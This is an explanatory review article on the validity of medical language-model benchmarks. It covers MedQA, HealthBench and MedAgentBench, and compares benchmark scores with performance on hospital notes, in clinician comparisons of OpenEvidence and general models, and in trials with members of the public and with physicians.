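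How logical a reply seems is a poor guide to its accuracy. Afolabi and colleagues asked five physicians to rate three models' replies to 30 medical questions from an online forum. On a five-point scale, the models scored almost the same for logical consistency, between 4.02 and 4.10, but their accuracy scores ranged from 3.49 to 4.03.

Which side is right depends on how the explanation will be used. The woman's doctor has to decide about one patient. She can check each stated reason against the record and look for what the model left out, so a justification is useful to her even if the model composed it after reaching its answer. A hospital that wants to know how the model will treat its next thousand patients learns much less from well-written justifications, because it needs to know what makes the model's answers change.

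The comparison with doctors is less convincing because none of these studies blanked out findings or planted wrong hints for physicians, who may also follow a colleague's note without saying so. We therefore can't tell whether 10% for causal steps, or 80% for following a bad hint, is worse than a doctor's result would be. Jiang and colleagues want researchers to extend such experiments from multiple-choice questions to free-text diagnoses. For the woman with the swollen calf, that could mean giving models and doctors the same record with and without the nurse's note, then checking whether the diagnosis changes and whether the explanation says why.

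## Do benchmark scores predict how a system performs with real patients?

Nobody knows yet, because there is very little data on what happens to patients after they or their doctors act on a model's advice. Researchers have tested easier parts of the question by comparing benchmark questions with the problems people take to doctors, checking whether models that do well on exams also do well on hospital notes, and measuring how much people gain from using a model that scores well alone. In these studies, exam scores were poor predictors of which model would do best on hospital notes or how well people would do with a model's help.

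### Content, criterion and construct validity

Psychologists can't measure intelligence or depression directly, so they use tests and then have to show that the scores measure what they are meant to measure. They call the trait or ability behind the scores a construct. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to medical benchmarks. It starts from a 1955 paper in which the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl distinguished three kinds of validity.

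Content validity is how well a test's questions or tasks represent everything it is supposed to cover. MedAgentBench has ten kinds of task, and none requires the model to judge whether a treatment suits the patient. It therefore has low content validity as a test of a doctor's work with health records. Experts can assess content validity from the tasks alone.

A test's criterion validity is how well its scores predict an outcome outside the test. If models with higher MedQA scores also diagnosed more real patients correctly, MedQA would have criterion validity as a test of diagnosis. Researchers have long studied medical licensing exams this way, by comparing doctors' scores with their later careers. But an exam that predicts how doctors perform may not predict how models perform, because a model can earn the same score in a different way.

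Construct validity is the degree to which differences in scores come from differences in the ability the test is meant to measure. The scores should agree with other measures of that ability and not depend on anything unrelated. The construct validity of reasoning recall on MedCaseReasoning is doubtful, because recall correlates more closely with the length of a model's reasoning trace than with the model's diagnostic accuracy.

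In 1989 the psychologist Samuel Messick argued that evidence about a test's content and about outcomes all counts as evidence for construct validity, and that researchers validate an interpretation of a score, not the test itself. For example, a high MedHallu score may support the claim that a model can spot false answers about research abstracts, but not the claim that it rarely makes things up. Similarly, whether MedQA is valid depends on what its scores are supposed to show.

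### Whose questions do benchmarks contain?

In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026), Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues at Apple studied the content of six benchmarks of consumers' health questions, including HealthBench. They had GPT-5.2 classify 18,707 questions by topic, purpose and type of patient. Two physicians reviewed a sample of 80 and judged 97% of the labels reasonable. The table compares the questions with the main reasons for visits to US doctors' offices.

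| | Share of benchmark questions | Share of office visits |
|---|---|---|
| New symptoms | 24.2% | 24% |
| Managing a chronic disease | 5.5% | 39% |
| Preventive care | 2.7% | 23% |

Questions that mention an older adult make up only 4.6% of the total, and questions about children 6.4%. Text copied from a medical record appears in 110 questions (0.6%). Thousands of questions in these benchmarks resemble what the woman with the swollen calf might ask a chatbot about why she is out of breath, but very few include anything like the letter from the hospital that operated on her knee.

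Visits to doctors are an imperfect standard because people use chatbots for different purposes. Rajkomar and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, in which nearly one in five concerned the user's own symptoms or managing a condition. The share in the benchmarks is about 30%, so they may not underrepresent such questions, although the two studies may define them differently. The count of older adults is too low if some people over 65 didn't mention their age.

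The shortage of mental health emergencies is harder to dismiss. Only 73 questions mention suicidal thoughts, and 62 of those come from posts on a medical forum. Just nine come from the newer benchmarks, which include HealthBench's conversations. A chatbot's overall score is therefore almost no evidence of how it would respond to a suicidal user. Rajkomar and colleagues claim only that the benchmarks don't show whether models do worse on the missing topics. They want every benchmark to come with a profile of its questions, much as reports of clinical trials describe the participants.

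Alaa and colleagues made a similar comparison for MedQA, using 100 hospital ward notes and 100 outpatient clinic notes. MedQA had a larger share of diagnosis questions and a smaller share of treatment questions, and its vignettes contained far fewer medical concepts than the notes.

### MedQA and matched hospital notes

Alaa and colleagues also examined the 100 most cited of 361 open-access papers on medical language models. They report that 60% tested models on public benchmarks built from medical exams and 40% used hospital data. MedQA was the most common benchmark. The share that used real exam questions may be lower than 60%, because the paper's appendix counts vignettes written by researchers in the exam category.

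They then tested MedQA's criterion validity with records from a large academic hospital. For each question whose correct answer was a drug or a diagnosis, they searched for about ten notes in which a doctor had mentioned that drug or diagnosis in the assessment and plan section. They removed the plan from each note, replaced the exam vignette with the rest, and asked the original question with its original answer options. They don't report how many questions or notes this produced.

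The table shows the results for seven models. We calculated the last column from the other three, assuming that every question had the same number of notes.

| Model | MedQA | All matched notes | Notes for questions it got right | Notes for questions it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
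| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

When a model had answered an exam question correctly, it was right on only 29–56% of the matching notes. Llama 3 rose from second from last on MedQA to first on the notes, while GPT-4 fell from second to sixth. Alaa and colleagues describe the correlation between the two scores as modest, but we calculate it at −0.06, which is close to zero. GPT-4 often gave no answer to questions about the notes, which may explain its fall. Without GPT-4, the correlation is still only about 0.18, though six models are too few for a reliable estimate.

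The paper also concludes that a correct exam answer hardly improves the prediction for a real case, because the figures in the fourth column are only slightly higher than those in the third. This comparison hides much of the effect because the two columns overlap. PMY MedLlama got 75% of the exam questions right, so three-quarters of its notes count in both columns, and the two figures can't differ much. The last column provides a better comparison. PMY MedLlama was right on 45% of the notes for questions it had answered correctly and on about 9% of the others. Three other models were at least twice as accurate on notes for questions they had answered correctly. MedQA therefore gave some indication of which topics a model could handle, but didn't show which model would do best.

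The matching may also have produced questions that made little sense. For example, the exam question about the woman with the swollen calf, whose answer is a lung clot, could have been matched with the note of a man with a broken hip who had a lung clot five years ago. None of the options would then be a good answer to "Which of the following is the most likely diagnosis?" Alaa and colleagues accept that sharing an answer may be a poor measure of how similar two cases are. They suggest that models did worse on the notes partly because real cases come without answer options, but according to their appendix, they kept the options. Irrelevant detail in the notes and poor matching are more likely reasons. All seven models are also old, so the experiment is more useful as a method than as a measure of current systems.

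### General models against OpenEvidence and UpToDate

If two studies of the same kind of system reach opposite conclusions, at least one of their scores must be a poor guide for some purposes. This happened in June 2026 with OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers doctors' questions from the medical literature. A team at NYU Langone, a New York hospital group, published a comparison in *Nature Medicine* of OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI (a similar tool from a long-established medical reference) and three general models. heise online's *Medicine* gives these scores:

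| | MedQA | HealthBench | Real questions (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | Lower |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | Lower |

The last column covers 100 questions based on doctors' real queries. Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that the team added them after peer reviewers objected that the general models might have been trained on the benchmark answers. Three physicians from a group of 12 rated each answer without knowing which system had produced it.

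An earlier version of the study suggests that HealthBench scores depend on which model marks the answers. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, used 500 questions from each benchmark and had GPT-4.1 mark the answers. OpenEvidence scored 74.3% on HealthBench and UpToDate 75.2%, about 12 and 14 points higher than in the published article, where a panel of three models marked the answers. The two tools' MedQA scores are identical in both versions, which suggests that the team reused the tools' answers. If so, the change in marking probably caused the drop on HealthBench, and on the benchmarks the published article compares OpenEvidence's answers from September 2025 with those of newer general models.

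Later in June, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, reported the opposite result. They collected 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence during one week. Physicians in the matching specialty saw two systems' answers side by side and chose the better one on each of five qualities, or called them equal. The main measure was the win difference:

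> Win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

A system's win difference is the percentage of comparisons it wins minus the percentage it loses, with ties counted in the total. For accuracy, OpenEvidence had a win difference of 24.7%, compared with −1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, −2.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and −21.1% for GPT-5.5. OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, completeness, the quality of its sources and how easily a doctor could verify the answer.

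| | *Nature Medicine* comparison | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the real questions | An organisation's ChatGPT service | OpenEvidence |
| Number of real questions | 100 | 620 |
| Physicians | 12, from one institution | 149, from 36 states |
| Marking | Each answer separately | Two answers side by side |
| Best system | Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenEvidence |

In each study, the real questions came from users of the kind of system that performed best. Doctors may use OpenEvidence to look up a dose and ChatGPT for other problems, so each set of questions could favour the tool it came from. Adam Rodman, a physician who took part in neither study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple look-ups and a general model for second opinions on difficult cases.

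The source of the questions can't fully explain why the two studies disagree. Feng and colleagues also used 187 questions from HealthBench, and OpenEvidence won on those too, with a win difference of 14.1% for accuracy. In the *Nature Medicine* comparison, it came fourth of five on the same benchmark. The remaining differences between the studies are the marking, the system versions and the particular questions sampled. Answer length matters too. Every system in the Feng study had a positive win difference for accuracy when its answer was the longer of the two. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer 83% of the time, so its last place may partly reflect its brevity. OpenEvidence's answers were about as long as Claude's and Gemini's, so length doesn't explain its lead over those two.

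Feng and colleagues repeated the comparisons with the three general models as judges. The models usually agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, but they ranked the other systems differently, and which general model came second could depend on the judge. On a scale from −1 (the opposite order) to 1 (the same order), Gemini's rankings scored 0.47 against the physicians', Claude's 0.27 and GPT-5.5's −0.20. GPT-5.5's score was low partly because it favoured its own answers. The physicians did not agree closely with one another either, with kappas of 0.23 to 0.38 on four of the qualities and 0.09 on the fifth.

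Both studies have possible conflicts of interest. OpenEvidence emailed the physicians, ran the survey and paid those who completed it, although the researchers had no ties to the company and planned the analysis in advance. Of the 12,000 physicians it contacted, 149 (1.2%) finished the survey. Those without an OpenEvidence account also preferred its answers, but by a smaller margin. OpenEvidence has accused the NYU team of hiding a conflict of interest, because the team had earlier asked for access to OpenEvidence's system for an in-house product. Eric Oermann, who led the study, told Spichak that his team had followed the journal's disclosure rules. The 2025 version discloses that he has consulted for Google, which makes Gemini.

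In a third test, Zhao and colleagues ranked OpenEvidence first of ten systems on laboratory reports but seventh on standardized cases. A hospital would learn more by having its own doctors compare the tools on their own questions than from any of these rankings.

### When members of the public use a model

All the comparisons so far score what a model writes, but a patient benefits only if someone understands the answer and acts on it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, terrible headache at the cinema. They chose what to do, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three groups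 each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would, most often a web search or their own knowledge.

Given the whole scenario directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Participants who used the models did so less than 34.5% of the time, and the control group did better. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, compared with about 43% for participants, with or without a model.

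The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66–73% of their conversations with participants, compared with 95% when they were given the full scenario. Some participants left out important symptoms, and in 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. The woman with the swollen calf would probably not mention her leg either. The models also suggested an average of more than two conditions per conversation, of which only about a third were correct, and participants were poor at choosing between them. When two people described the same kind of brain bleed in very similar words, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

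Bean and colleagues then checked whether two kinds of benchmark could have predicted these results. They found 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, but the models' scores on them were largely unrelated to the participants' results for each scenario. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users gave a correct answer. For the second benchmark, the researchers replaced the participants with a model that played the patient. These simulated patients identified a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants, and their results did not predict which scenarios people would find difficult.

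The participants were not ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully or more anxiously. The trial also ran in autumn 2024, and newer models may be better at asking for missing symptoms. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better models will help real users. A higher MedQA score can't show whether they will, because the models in the trial already had enough knowledge to solve nearly all the scenarios.

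### Doctors with and without GPT-4

Doctors should be better than the public at using a model's advice, but their results also vary. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six unpublished cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their normal references. For each case, physicians in both groups listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely and proposed the next steps. Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in marked the whole answer.

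A second trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, gave 92 physicians five cases that required decisions about treatment and further care. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists the results of both trials and of a study in which 20 physicians worked on difficult journal cases with help from a Google medical model.

| Task | Physicians without the model | Physicians with the model | Model alone |
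|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, six cases | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Management, five cases | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Differential diagnosis, 302 journal cases | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

In the first trial, the model alone scored 18 points higher than physicians without it, but physicians who used it gained only two points, which could be due to chance. In the management trial, physicians who used the model gained 7.3 points of a possible 8 and did about as well as the model alone. On the journal cases, their gain was about half the model's lead. A hospital that knew only the scores in the last column would have expected the first trial to show the greatest benefit, but it showed the smallest.

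Several things may explain why GPT-4 helped physicians so little with diagnosis. Goh and colleagues had refined their instructions to GPT-4, while the physicians wrote theirs without training, and nine of the 25 who had access to the model had used such a system at most once. The marking also gave points for listing findings for and against each diagnosis, which a model can do at length in seconds. GPT-4's score when working alone comes from only three attempts at each of six cases. The management trial shows that doctors can benefit from a model, but physicians who used GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review.

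### Evidence from live care

These trials used written cases, so no patient could be helped or harmed. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists eight studies that compare models with physicians. One is the Boston emergency study, in which the model read real patients' records but did not affect their care. None of the eight measured what happened to patients after someone acted on a model's advice. The study closest to ongoing care used actors, who played patients in 100 scenarios over several visits. A version of Gemini 1.5 Flash made an appropriate plan at the first visit in 95% of cases, compared with 72% for 21 primary care physicians. But the physicians had to communicate by text chat, which they were not used to.

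Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak that there is not enough evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patients' outcomes. Rodman thinks tools like OpenEvidence and UpToDate shouldn't be judged that way, since nobody expects a reference work to change outcomes by itself. That argument is reasonable for a tool that looks up doses but less convincing for one that suggests a diagnosis, because a doctor who accepts the suggestion may order different tests and treatment.

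Trials in live care are difficult partly because serious errors are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that doctors miss a lung clot in one of every 200 breathless patients, and that a model would halve this rate. With 1,000 patients in each group, the expected number of missed clots would be five without the model and two or three with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. With 20,000 in each group, the expected numbers would be 100 and 50. The researchers would also have to count unnecessary CT scans and bleeding from blood thinners, because a model could find more clots by flagging every patient as a possible case.

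### Should benchmarks be fixed, validated or used only as a filter?

The main defence of benchmarks is that anyone can run one, such as MedQA, on a new model soon after its release and get a result that others can repeat. Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024 and published in 2026, by which time the models they had tested were out of date. Even in the *Nature Medicine* comparison, which mostly used benchmarks, all three general models had to be replaced between the first version and publication. Alaa and colleagues add that most researchers have no way to test a model inside a hospital, and that simulated patients and record systems are also constructed tests, which need validating as much as benchmarks do.

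A 2026 paper, *Position: Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI*, accepts that benchmarks are useful for developing methods and picking out promising models, but argues that they do not justify using a model on patients. According to the paper, many systems with high accuracy on past data have failed in practice, while some with modest scores have helped patients. It calls for more prospective studies, which follow patients from the start, and for policies that reward developers for running them.

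However, a benchmark works as a filter only if its scores help predict how models will perform in hospitals. If models' rankings on MedQA are unrelated to their rankings on hospital notes, as in the Alaa experiment, choosing the top three for a trial is little better than choosing three at random. Alaa and colleagues therefore want hospitals to test the benchmarks. Each hospital would compare models' benchmark scores with their accuracy on its own records and publish only the result, so patient data would stay in the hospital. Developers could then choose the benchmarks that had predicted performance in hospitals like the ones they hoped to supply.

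*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) focuses on how researchers build benchmarks. Its checklist, MedCheck, has 46 criteria covering five stages, from design to governance. The team applied it to 56 medical benchmarks and found widespread problems, including little connection to clinical practice, no protection against contamination, and no tests of whether models recognise their own uncertainty. A checklist is much cheaper than a trial and can prevent known mistakes, such as the hidden rules in MedAgentBench. But a benchmark could meet all 46 criteria and still fail to predict how a model performs with a hospital's patients.

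Sun, Gibbons and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that tests should measure the separate abilities behind a total score. They cite an analysis of 27 general language tasks in which three abilities (reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling) accounted for 82% of the differences between models. If researchers could identify the abilities behind medical tasks, they might be able to predict how a model would do on a task no benchmark contains. A hospital could then have doctors check only the cases in which the model's success was uncertain. Nobody has yet shown that this works for clinical tasks, and Sun and colleagues warn that abilities defined for people may not fit models.

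Hospital records alone can't settle the question. They would not have revealed the problem in the UK trial, where the models solved almost every case when they had all the information and failures appeared only when people used them. Trials with people can also test the benchmarks themselves. Bean and colleagues tested MedQA and simulated patients this way, and neither predicted the trial's results. If a benchmark did predict such results for several models, researchers would have some reason to trust its scores for the next one.
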